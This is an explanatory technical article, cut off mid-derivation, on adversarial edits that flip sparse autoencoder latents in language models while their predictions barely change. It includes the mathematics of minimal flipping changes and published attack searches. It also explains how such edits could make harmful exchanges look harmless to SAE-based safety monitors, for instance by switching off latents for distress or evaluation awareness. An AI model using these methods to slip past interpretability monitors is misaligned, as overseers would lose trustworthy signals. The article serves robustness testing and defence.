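# Small input changes that switch sparse autoencoder latents while a language model's outputs stay the same

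## Sparse autoencoders, their latents and what counts as a flip

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components, called latents, out of many thousands. Researchers or another language model label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, such as verbs of sudden movement or questions about medicine. SAEs are appealing mainly because a list of active labels is much easier to understand than several thousand raw numbers.

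The labels are useful only if they stay stable under small changes to the text. Experiments since 2025 show that changing one token can switch a chosen latent off, or switch another on, while the language model's behaviour seems to change little. Testing an SAE for this requires specifying what switched, how small the change to the text was, and in what sense the model's behaviour stayed the same.

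### From text to hidden states

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, then turns numbers back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) mentions sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among the tools for making sense of the numbers in between.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary (roughly 256,000 entries for Google's Gemma 2 models). The model uses a table to look up each token's embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then adds something to the vector at every position, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector at one token position after a given layer is the hidden state there. The word "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", but its hidden states differ after a few layers.

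In these models, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. An edit can therefore affect latents at the edited position and after it, but not before. For the same reason, a researcher who wants one vector for a whole sentence has to take it from the end. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each text and ran the SAE on the last hidden state, where they expected to find more of the sentence's content.

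After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This next-token distribution is the model's output in the strict sense. Longer answers come from picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating the procedure.

### The SAE equations and the cutoff

Write $h$ for the hidden state. The SAE has two steps, which Li and colleagues give as

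$$z = \phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per latent. Multiplying that row by $h$, entry by entry, summing, and adding the latent's bias from $b_{enc}$ gives the latent's encoder score. The function $\phi$ then sets most of the scores to zero, and what remains is the code $z$. A latent is active if its entry in $z$ is above zero. The decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ has one column per latent, so $\hat{h}$, the reconstruction, is a weighted sum of the columns of the active latents plus a constant. Training pulls $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping the number of active latents low. (Some released SAEs subtract $b_{dec}$ from $h$ before encoding. Replacing $b_{enc}$ with $b_{enc} - W_{enc}b_{dec}$ brings them back to the form above.)

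When a latent flips depends on $\phi$, which has three common versions. ReLU keeps every positive score and zeroes the rest, so the cutoff is zero for all latents. JumpReLU learns a separate cutoff for each latent during training, leaving scores above it unchanged and setting scores below it to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and zeroes the others, so it has no fixed cutoff, and whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' scores.

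A toy SAE with five latents makes the difference visible. Let the hidden state have just two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and let latent 1 have the encoder row $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the bias $-0.2$. Its score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 = 1.8$. Now a small edit to the text moves the hidden state to $(1.7, 1.1)$, and the score of latent 1 drops to 1.7. The other four latents have rows and biases of their own:

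| Latent | Score before | Score after | JumpReLU cutoff | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK, k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | on → on | on → on | on → on |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | on → on | off → off | on → **off** |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.3 | on → on | on → on | off → **on** |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.4 | on → **off** | off → off | off → off |
| 5 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.2 | off → off | off → off | off → off |

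The same change to the same hidden state flips one latent under ReLU, none under JumpReLU and two under TopK. Under TopK, latent 2 turns off even though its own score does not change, because latent 3 overtakes it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found losses of this kind in TopK SAEs after paraphrasing the text, mostly among latents that are rarely active.

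Flips also differ in how much they change the reconstruction. Turning off latent 4 under ReLU removes only 0.1 times its decoder column, while turning off latent 2 under TopK removes 0.9 times its column. When a JumpReLU latent turns off, the reconstruction always loses at least the cutoff times that latent's column. A count of flips doesn't show these differences, so it helps to record the latents' scores too.

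Real SAEs are far wider than the toy one. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has hidden states with 3,584 dimensions, and one of the SAEs that Li and colleagues tested on it has about 131,000 latents, more than 36 per dimension.

The usual justification for such widths is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many almost perpendicular ones, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks make use of this. Given five features and two dimensions, a network stored only two of the features when they were common, but all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were rare enough. Superposition also causes interference. When one feature is active, the others look slightly active too, which could wrongly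 push a latent over its cutoff. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Cammarata has since argued, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the best-known evidence for superposition in image models was misread. In preliminary audits of a 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata estimates that around 90% of what the essay calls "neuron poles" have one main job. If that is right, SAEs lose much of their original rationale, though anyone already relying on one still needs to know whether its latents flip.

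### Why the latents can change and the predictions not

Researchers normally run a copy of the hidden state $h$ through the SAE and inspect $z$. The language model computes its predictions from the original $h$ and never receives $\hat{h}$, so a flip cannot change those predictions. The edit to the text changes $h$, which may affect the latents, the predictions, both or neither.

There is some reason to expect the model's predictions to change less abruptly than the SAE's latents. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed hidden states in the middle of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, along chosen directions at about 2 million token positions and measured how far the next-token distribution moved. When they pushed towards the SAE's reconstruction, the output typically hardly changed at first, forming a plateau, and then changed more. *Evaluating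 Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also describes plateaus around hidden states that the model itself produced. A latent close to its cutoff has no such plateau, because it switches on at one exact score, and nothing requires the model's later layers to change their behaviour at that score. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so the plateau is only a plausible mechanism for larger models.

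This changes if the researcher replaces $h$ with the reconstruction inside the model. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed an earlier finding that this swap alters predictions much more than moving $h$ the same distance in a random direction. The difference mostly disappeared when they used random directions that share the statistics of real hidden states, though it varied by layer. A flip test should therefore leave the SAE out of the forward pass when measuring predictions. Otherwise the reconstruction error gets mixed up with the effect of the edit, and every flip feeds into the output.

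### A flip, a small change, an unchanged output

Li and colleagues define a flip by comparing a latent's status on two texts. Let $z^{(t)}$ be the value of latent $t$ on the original text $x$ and $z'^{(t)}$ its value on the edited text $x'$. Then

$$\text{flip}_t(x, x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if exactly one of } z^{(t)},\ z'^{(t)} \text{ is above zero} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fall in a latent's value counts as a flip only if it reaches zero, so a drop from 0.01 to zero counts but a drop from 9 to 2 does not. In one example, Li and colleagues replaced "to" with "mycelium" in the headline "Colgate to cut workforce", and the latent they were targeting dropped from the 4th-highest score to the 1,247th.

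They measure the size of a change by edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into the other. In that headline, swapping "to" for "mycelium" counts as one edit, and so does adding a token at the end.

Edit distance is easy to compute and matches what a person at a keyboard can do, but it is a weak measure of how much the meaning changes. Li and colleagues assume that the distance in meaning between two texts always lies between $L_1$ and $L_2$ times their edit distance, for some positive constants. Both bounds look doubtful. Inserting "not" is one edit and can reverse a sentence, so $L_2$ has to be large, which makes the upper bound loose. Completely rewording a sentence may take ten edits and leave its meaning unchanged, which violates the lower bound. Li and colleagues present edit distance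 as a practical proxy that holds locally, and for one-token edits it is a fair way to limit a search, but it can't show that the edited text still means the same thing.

The other way to measure a change uses embeddings instead of tokens. We add a vector $\delta$ to the embedding of one token and require that $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. Because lengths vary continuously, we can use calculus to look for the shortest $\delta$ that pushes a latent to its cutoff (the distance to the cutoff is the latent's margin). The altered embedding usually belongs to no token, so nobody could type it. If no $\delta$ within this bound flips the latent, then no replacement token whose embedding lies within $\epsilon$ of the original's will flip it either. But finding a $\delta$ that flips the latent does not guarantee that a real token will do the same.

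The number $\epsilon$ also means little without a typical distance to compare it with. For hidden states, Lee and Heimersheim report that two states from real text lie about 82 units apart on average in the layer they studied, so a change of size 1 is small there. The same change might be very large in another model or among embeddings.

The remaining condition concerns the output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With $P$ for the next-token distribution on the original text and $Q$ for the one on the edited text,

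$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions give zero.

Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The model gives them 70% and 30% on the original text, and 60% and 40% after the edit. Then the divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.4)$, or about 0.022 nats. If the edit had swapped the two original probabilities, the divergence would be 0.34 nats, about sixteen times as large. The divergence also depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$. Going from 99% and 1% to 90% and 10% gives 0.071 nats, and the reverse gives 0.144. Lee and Heimersheim put the original prediction first. Figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same order.

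Put together, the claim under test is that for a given text $x$ and latent $t$ there is an edited text $x'$ such that

$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad \text{flip}_t(x, x') = 1, \qquad KL(P\,\|\,Q) \le \tau$$

where $d$ is the edit distance (or the length of $\delta$) and $\tau$ is the largest change in output that the tester is willing to call no change. It is best to choose $\tau$ before looking at the results. Leaving out the KL condition would make the test nearly worthless, since many flips are correct. Change "Colgate to cut workforce" to "Colgate to cut prices" and a latent for layoffs ought to go off.

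Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states to detect a broad property, such as whether a headline is about business, and found that the classifiers worked almost as well on the edited texts. They did not measure KL divergence, and their condition is looser than the one above because a headline can stay recognisably about business while much else about it changes.

### Where the question came from

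The question is older than SAEs. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani et al., 2017) showed that two similar images with the same predicted label could get very different explanations from an image classifier. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) extended this work to text classifiers with an algorithm called ExplainFooler. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024), a note from Anthropic, reversed the output of a classifier built on SAE latents by adding text that activated one particular latent, but it added whole sentences and did not check the language model's predictions. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., December 2024) came closer. It found inputs that stopped SAE-based detectors from flagging SQL, a database language, while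 the model kept writing it, though less often correctly. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li et al., May 2025) seems to be the first full study of small edits and SAE latents. It was presented at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026 under a title without the word "illusions".

The milder title is probably fairer. Ghorbani and colleagues had already noted that the explanations they disturbed were correct in a narrow sense, because each accurately described the network's sensitivity at its own input. Likewise, an SAE's arithmetic is exact, and a latent flips when its value actually crosses a cutoff. But the latent's label may be wrong if people take it to describe the text's meaning or what the model is about to do.

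### What the labels are for in 2026

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, suggests that SAEs now serve mainly as an investigative tool at the company. Researchers start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for important latents active in it, such as ones that represent distress or the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. They then use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts, or as parts of a diagram that traces how the behaviour came about. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits, including monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. The update is about monitoring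 in general rather than SAEs, but greater use of such monitors makes it more important that any label used in one is correct.

If a stray word can switch off the latent for distress, the latent's inactivity on a transcript is poor evidence that there was no distress. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker makes the problem worse. Li and colleagues worry about users who write prompts that make a harmful exchange look harmless to an SAE-based monitor. They also say that their results are not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest using such attacks to find unreliable latents and filter them out.

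The damage from one flip depends on how the monitor combines token positions. An SAE normally processes one position at a time, and even a short transcript yields thousands of readings. Bricken and colleagues compared classifiers that used only the last token with classifiers that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. If a classifier uses only the last token, one flip there is enough to remove the latent's signal. If it uses the highest value, an edit must turn the latent off at every position where it was active to remove the signal, but can cause a false alarm by turning it on at just one position.

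## Calculating the smallest change that flips a latent

The encoder is linear until it applies the cutoff, so a short calculation gives the smallest hidden-state change that could flip a latent. Limiting how much the model's predictions change takes a second, approximate calculation. Turning these results into a text edit is harder, because a user can choose tokens but can't set the hidden state directly.

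### Latents with a fixed cutoff

Write $a$ for a latent's encoder score, $w$ for its encoder row and $\theta$ for its cutoff, and let the margin be $m = a - \theta$, which is positive when the latent is active. Moving the hidden state from $h$ to $h + \delta$ changes the score by exactly $w^\top\delta$. The latent reaches its cutoff when $w^\top\delta = -m$. Since $w^\top\delta$ equals $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, the shortest such $\delta$ lies along $w$, and its length is

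$$\|\delta\|_{\min} = \frac{|m|}{\|w\|}$$

Latent 1 in the toy SAE has the row $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and a score of 1.8. To turn it off, the hidden state has to move at least 1.3 units with the JumpReLU cutoff of 0.5, or 1.8 units with ReLU.

Dividing by $\|w\|$ matters when comparing latents because ranking them by raw margin can put them in the wrong order. A latent with a margin of 2 and a row of length 4 is 0.5 from flipping, while one with a margin of 1 and a row of length 1 is at a distance of 1.

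The direction of the change matters even more. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the cosine between $w$ and a randomly chosen direction is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 3,584 dimensions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, that is about 1/60, so a random change has to be roughly 60 times as long as the shortest change that flips the same latent. A latent can therefore be very stable under random noise and still flip under a small change along $w$.

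The formula also covers BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs during training, because it uses an estimated threshold afterwards, as Huang and colleagues note. A tester needs to check how the SAE's developers scaled its input. The SAEs in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026), for instance, read hidden states rescaled to length 1. The distance then refers to the rescaled state, and lengthening the original state without changing its direction doesn't change any score.

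Chaudhry and colleagues also study the optimisation problem that an SAE encoder approximately solves, which is to find the best sparse code for $h$. The best code can change sharply when $h$ changes slightly, and the bound on that change grows as the dictionary's directions overlap more. A better encoder would therefore not necessarily stop a latent from flipping.

### TopK latents

Under TopK the cutoff moves with the other latents' scores. Suppose latent $i$ is one of the $k$ selected latents. Only $k-1$ other latents are selected, so $i$ can lose its place only if at least one unselected latent $j$ overtakes it. The gap between the two scores changes by $(w_i - w_j)^\top\delta$, and the argument used for a fixed cutoff gives the distance at which they tie. The smallest of these distances is a lower bound on any change that pushes $i$ out:

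$$\|\delta\| \ \ge\ \min_{j \text{ unselected}} \frac{a_i - a_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

The bound is exact if the other $k-1$ selected latents still outrank $i$ at the nearest tie. Any further movement then puts $j$ above $i$ too, so $k$ latents outrank $i$ and it is no longer selected. If one of those $k-1$ latents has already dropped below $i$, $j$ takes its place and $i$ stays selected.

Huang and colleagues point out a second way a TopK latent can turn off. Their SAEs apply a ReLU after the selection, so a latent among the top $k$ is still inactive if its score is zero or negative. This is common at large $k$, where the $k$th highest score is often negative. For such SAEs, the lower bound is the smaller of the expression above and $a_i/\|w_i\|$. The second distance is always enough to turn the latent off, so the bound is exact whenever that distance is the smaller one.

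The toy SAE, with $k = 2$, shows both cases. Give latents 2 to 5 the rows $(0.3, 0.9)$, $(-0.5, 1)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which fit the scores in the earlier table. Latents 1 and 2 are the selected ones, and these are the distances at which something happens to them:

| Event | Latent 1 (score 1.8) | Latent 2 (score 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent 1 ranks above it | – | already true |
| Latent 2 ranks above it | 2.85 | – |
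| Latent 3 ranks above it | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Latent 4 ranks above it | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Latent 5 ranks above it | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| Its own score reaches zero | 1.80 | 0.95 |

For latent 2 the bound is 0.25, and it is exact because latent 1 still has the highest score when latent 3's score reaches latent 2's. The edit in the earlier example moved the hidden state by 0.32, which was enough to flip latent 2. For latent 1 the bound is 0.98, but latent 1 stays on at that distance because latent 2's score is by then well below both of the others. Latent 1 goes off at 1.80, when its score reaches zero.

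A tighter bound takes little extra work. Latent $i$ leaves the selection only if $k$ other latents rank above it, so the tighter bound is the $k$th smallest of the distances needed for each other latent to overtake it, counting those already above it as zero. For latent 1 that gives 2.11. Since 1.80 is smaller, the calculation now finds the true answer. The tighter bound is worth using for latents near the top of the selection, where the simple bound can be far too low.

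To turn on, an inactive latent must score higher than at least one selected latent if it is outside the top $k$. If a ReLU follows the selection, its score must also be positive. It must meet both conditions, so the larger of the two distances is the lower bound on the change needed.

Huang and colleagues use the gap between a latent's score and the cutoff, which they call the active margin. It predicts many of the flips they observed under paraphrase, but it does not account for $\|w_i - w_j\|$. The scores of two latents with nearly parallel rows rise and fall together, so closing even a small gap between them can take a large change.

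### How much a flip changes the predictions

So far nothing stops $\delta$ from changing what the model predicts. For small changes, the KL divergence between the original next-token distribution and the new one is approximately

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

Here $p$ is the vector of original token probabilities, and $J$ contains the rate at which each token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) changes with each coordinate of $h$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the predictions with respect to the hidden state. There is no linear term in $\delta$ because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at $\delta = 0$.

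*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the same quantity more intuitively, as half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance and the divergence are both zero.

The two-token examples from the previous section show that the approximation can err in either direction when the change is large. For a shift from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, it gives 0.0205 nats, close to the true value of 0.0216. For a shift from 99% and 1% to 90% and 10%, it gives 0.028 against a true value of 0.071, and for the reverse shift it gives 0.26 against 0.144. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* makes the general point that neither the approximation nor the true value bounds the other globally. On real models, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories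 in Transformers*, found the formula strongly predictive for random hidden-state changes of moderate size.

Now combine this with the flip condition. The next formula is a derivation made for this text, not a published result about SAEs. We want the $\delta$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$ while satisfying $w^\top\delta = -m$. At the minimum, $F\delta$ must be proportional to $w$, so $\delta$ is proportional to $F^{-1}w$. Scaling it to meet the condition gives

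$$\delta^* = -\,m\,\frac{F^{-1}w}{w^\top F^{-1}w}, \qquad KL_{\min} \approx \frac{m^2}{2\,w^\top F^{-1}w}$$

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) already proves the same formula for steering, where a researcher adds a vector to a hidden state to make the model favour, say, the past tense. The steering version uses a concept direction in place of the encoder row.

Take a hidden state with two coordinates, the first of which affects the predictions strongly and the second hardly at all:

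$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad |m| = 0.2$$

Suppose the latent is off because it is 0.2 below its cutoff. Moving straight along $w$ means $\delta = (0.12, 0.16)$, which has length 0.2 and changes the predictions by $\frac{1}{2}(4 \times 0.0144 + 0.01 \times 0.0256)$, or about 0.029 nats. The formula instead gives $\delta^* = (0.0005, 0.25)$, which changes them by about 0.0003 nats. This step is 25% longer and also switches the latent on, but it disturbs the predictions about 93 times less.

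As the second diagonal entry of $F$ shrinks towards zero, so does the change in the predictions needed to flip the latent. In general, we can split $w$ into a part $w_0$, which lies in directions with no effect on the predictions, and the rest. If $w_0$ is not zero, moving a distance $|m|/\|w_0\|$ along it flips the latent without changing the predictions, to second order. When $w_0$ is short, this distance is long, and the approximation may no longer hold.

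### How much of an encoder row the predictions depend on

In the models that Wang and colleagues measured, most directions have very little effect on the next token. They summarise the eigenvalues of $F$ by an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that noticeably affect it. In GPT-2 Small, the effective rank rises from about 18 of 768 dimensions at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it is between three and six of 4,096, though they calculated those figures from only the 50 most sensitive directions.

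Suppose that those 50 directions do carry nearly all of the effect in an 8-billion-parameter model, and that an encoder row points in a random direction. The 50 directions would then contain about 1.2% of the row's squared length, and avoiding them entirely would make the shortest flip only about 0.6% longer. Real encoder rows are not random, and the row of a latent for a word the model is about to produce probably lies partly along the sensitive directions. Still, the row would have to lie almost entirely within them before every short flip noticeably changed the model's output.

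Wang and colleagues obtained much smaller gains in practice than the factor of 93 in the toy example. They compared their method with an otherwise identical one that weights all directions equally. For the same change in the target concept, the simpler method disturbed the unrelated tokens more, by median factors of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B (early and middle layers for the last two). But they derived their concept directions from the model's output, so those directions have no component that leaves the predictions unchanged. An encoder row can have such a component, so the factor could be a good deal larger for SAE latents, though I don't think the existing numbers settle it.

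The same difference matters when inverting $F$, which is usually close to singular. Wang and colleagues use the pseudoinverse in their theorem, which assumes that the target direction lies wholly within the directions that affect the output. For an encoder row that doesn't, the pseudoinverse discards $w_0$ and gives a substantial divergence for a flip that barely changes the output. Using $(F + \alpha I)^{-1}$ with a small positive $\alpha$ avoids this. Here $\alpha$ sets how heavily the length of the change is penalized. As it goes from very small to very large, the solution moves from the path with the lowest divergence to the straight path along $w$.

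Nobody needs to build $F$ to do this. Mudarisov and colleagues describe how to multiply it by any vector $v$:

1. Run a forward derivative through the remaining layers to get $u = Jv$, the rate at which the logits change as $h$ moves along $v$.
2. Multiply each $u_i$ by its token's probability and subtract that probability times $p^\top u$.
3. Run a backward pass from the logits to the hidden state.

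A standard iterative solver such as conjugate gradients can then find $(F + \alpha I)^{-1}w$ from a series of such products. Mudarisov and colleagues turn off key-value caching, which could let part of the computation bypass the altered hidden state, and sum the results in 32-bit precision. Rounding in a 16-bit forward pass can obscure a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

The formula is more reliable for choosing a direction than for estimating the KL divergence. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small synthetic model where they could find the best direction exactly. Typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which their theory guarantees the approximation, yet the median cosine between the formula's direction and the best one was at least 0.997. A tester should therefore use $F$ to propose $\delta^*$, then run the model on $h + \delta^*$ and report the measured KL divergence.

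A measured divergence of zero shows only that the prediction for the next token is unchanged. The altered hidden state can affect later predictions through attention, so a direction that has no effect on the next token may still affect the one after. To cover a longer answer, the tester has to add the divergences at later positions, each of which adds a term to $F$. A direction is then free only if it has no effect at any of these positions.

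### From hidden states back to embeddings

An input that produces $h + \delta^*$ may not exist. A more realistic calculation changes the embedding $e$ of one token and passes that change through the model's early layers to $h$. If $g$ is the gradient of the latent's encoder score with respect to $e$, then to first order the smallest embedding change that flips the latent has length $|m|/\|g\|$. For TopK, the gap $a_i - a_j$ replaces the score.

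In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of gradient to find which input tokens influence a prediction. They show that the gradient's length is the largest movement along a chosen output direction per unit of embedding change. Their output directions are in the final layer, but the argument also applies to an encoder row at the SAE's layer. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position in the text, so a tester can see where a small change would move the latent most.

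The output condition can also be written in terms of changes to the embedding $e$. If $J_e$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to $e$, and $F_{out}$ is the Fisher information at that state, then $F_e = J_e^\top F_{out}J_e$ replaces $F$. Liu and colleagues show that $F_e$ is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at the original input. The curvature of the layers in between doesn't contribute, because the divergence has zero gradient at that input.

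The full problem is then to push the score towards its cutoff as far as two limits allow:

$$\max_{\delta}\ s\,\big[a(e+\delta) - a(e)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \qquad KL(P\,\|\,Q_\delta) \le \tau$$

Here $s$ is $+1$ for turning a latent on and $-1$ for turning it off, and $Q_\delta$ is the model's prediction after the change. The latent flips if the maximum exceeds $|m|$. For small changes, the best direction is $s(F_e + \alpha I)^{-1}g$, where $\alpha$ depends on which limit binds.

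Whether a latent can be flipped depends on both $\epsilon$ and $\tau$, so a result that reports only one of these limits is incomplete. In the worked example, with $w$ now read as the gradient $g$ and $F$ as $F_e$, no flip is possible at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.01$ nats, because only the straight path is short enough and it changes the output by 0.029 nats. If $\epsilon$ is raised to 0.25, the path that changes the output by 0.0003 nats is also short enough, and the latent can be flipped.

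The length $|m|/\|g\|$ is an estimate that may be too high or too low, because the score is not linear in $e$ as it is in the hidden state $h$, where $|m|/\|w\|$ is the true minimum. The usual remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradients and repeat. If this finds a flip, the length of the total change is an upper bound on the smallest change. If it finds none, a flip may still exist within the limit, and ruling it out would require a proof that covers every $\delta$ of length up to $\epsilon$.

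No published experiment appears to have measured the smallest embedding change that flips an SAE latent.

### What continuous changes can do that tokens cannot

There is better evidence on how far embedding changes can move a model's output. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, added freely chosen vectors to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens of a random text and optimised them so that the model would continue with a particular random string. The longest string that the method could force about half the time grew in proportion to the number of altered positions:

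$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The multiplier $\kappa$ ranged from about 24 to 128 across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so changing a single embedding could determine dozens of output tokens. In one example, changing 25 of the 1,024 coordinates of one embedding made a model continue "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". In the smallest Pythia model, the effect did not weaken when up to about 100 tokens separated the altered position from the forced output.

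These changes touch few positions or coordinates, but Fort set no limit on their norm, and in the "turtle" example one coordinate moved by more than 8. The results therefore don't help in choosing $\epsilon$. They show why an embedding search needs the KL limit, since an unrestricted vector at one position can change almost anything about the output.

Replacing tokens was far less effective than altering embeddings. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, Fort had to replace roughly eight tokens to force one output token (a multiplier of $\kappa \approx 0.12$), while altering one embedding could force about 24. He explains the gap by the number of bits each attack can set. Choosing one of 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits, whereas a vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has 8,192. By that count, the multiplier for token replacement should be about 0.002 times that of the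 embedding attack, and the measured ratio was about 0.005.

Replacing the token at a given position can change the embedding only in a limited number of ways, because each of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens gives one displacement with a fixed direction and length. If these displacements pointed in random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the best of them would have a cosine of only 0.07 or 0.08 with the gradient. Real embeddings are more organised than that, but the estimate suggests that even a well-chosen token mostly moves the embedding perpendicular to the gradient.

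Those sideways movements may change the predictions, and they are often too large for the gradient to approximate their effects accurately. Li and colleagues therefore use gradients only to propose tokens, then run the model and the SAE on each sampled candidate to check how the latents change.

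## Searching for one token that changes the whole set of active latents

Li and colleagues also ran population-level attacks, in which replacing or adding one token has to change the whole set of most active latents. This is harder than flipping a single latent. An untargeted edit moves the set away from the original text's latents in any direction, while a targeted edit moves it towards the latents of a second, unrelated text.

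### Choosing the texts

Each trial uses a pair of texts from one of four datasets. The search edits the first text and leaves the second alone.

| Dataset | First text | Second text | Length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | business headline | sports headline | 5–10 |
| SST2 | positive film comment | negative film comment | 10–20 |
| AdvBench | harmful request | harmless question | 10–20 |
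| Art & Science | sentence on art or the humanities | sentence on science or technology | 20–30 |

Li and colleagues tested four JumpReLU SAEs, two on Gemma 2 2B and two on Gemma 2 9B, and one TopK SAE on Llama 3 8B. For each SAE and dataset, they picked 200 pairs of unrelated texts that shared less than 30% of their most active latents (35% for Gemma 2 2B). This low starting overlap leaves room for a targeted edit to increase it.

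This selection gives each SAE its own set of pairs, so differences between SAEs may partly come from differences between their texts. Choosing pairs for their low overlap also means that almost any edit would raise the overlap slightly on average. The increase is probably only a few percentage points, since the pairs in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, the first version of the study, had average overlaps of 31% and 33% in its two datasets.

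A business headline and a sports headline share nearly a third of their top latents, probably in part because the input in every trial ends with the same five words, "The previous sentence is about". The SAE encodes the hidden state at the last of these words.

A tester should report which closing phrase they used, because overlap figures obtained with one phrase may not hold for another. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied ordinary prompts and found that changes to the surrounding context or format produced larger recurring shifts in latents than small edits to words or punctuation, in all 27 SAEs they examined. A different closing phrase may therefore activate different latents at the last position.

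### The concept overlap ratio

Write $I_k(z)$ for the set of the $k$ most active latents in the code $z$. The concept overlap ratio of two texts is the share of these sets that they have in common:

$$\text{overlap}(x, x') = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

In the toy SAE with $k = 2$, latents 1 and 2 score highest before the edit, and latents 1 and 3 score highest after it. The two sets share one latent out of two, so the overlap is 50%. With $k = 100$, an edited text that kept 24 of the original's top 100 latents would have an overlap of 24%.

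Some researchers instead divide the number of shared latents by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets. For sets of equal size, an overlap of $r$ is $r/(2-r)$ on that scale, so 24% becomes about 14%. The same edit can look much more damaging on this measure, so anyone comparing studies has to check which one each study used.

The first version of the study sets $k$ to the number of latents active on the second text. This number is normally constant for a TopK SAE but varies between texts for a JumpReLU SAE, so the edited text can have more or fewer than $k$ active latents. If it has more, a latent can drop out of the top $k$ without turning off, so a fall in overlap isn't a count of flips. If it has fewer, latents at zero fill the remaining places, and the result depends on how the code breaks ties. Ranking those latents by their encoder scores is a simple way to avoid arbitrary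 choices.

The ratio, like a count of flips, doesn't measure how much each latent's activation changed, so it helps to also report the total activation of the latents that left the set.

### Why the search uses two measures

Trying every token at every position would be slow, so the search uses gradients to decide which tokens are worth trying. Let $L$ be a smooth loss that the search wants to reduce, $g$ its gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, and $e_v$ the embedding of the token currently there. Replacing that token with $\tilde v$ changes the loss by approximately

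$$\Delta L \approx g^\top(e_{\tilde v} - e_v)$$

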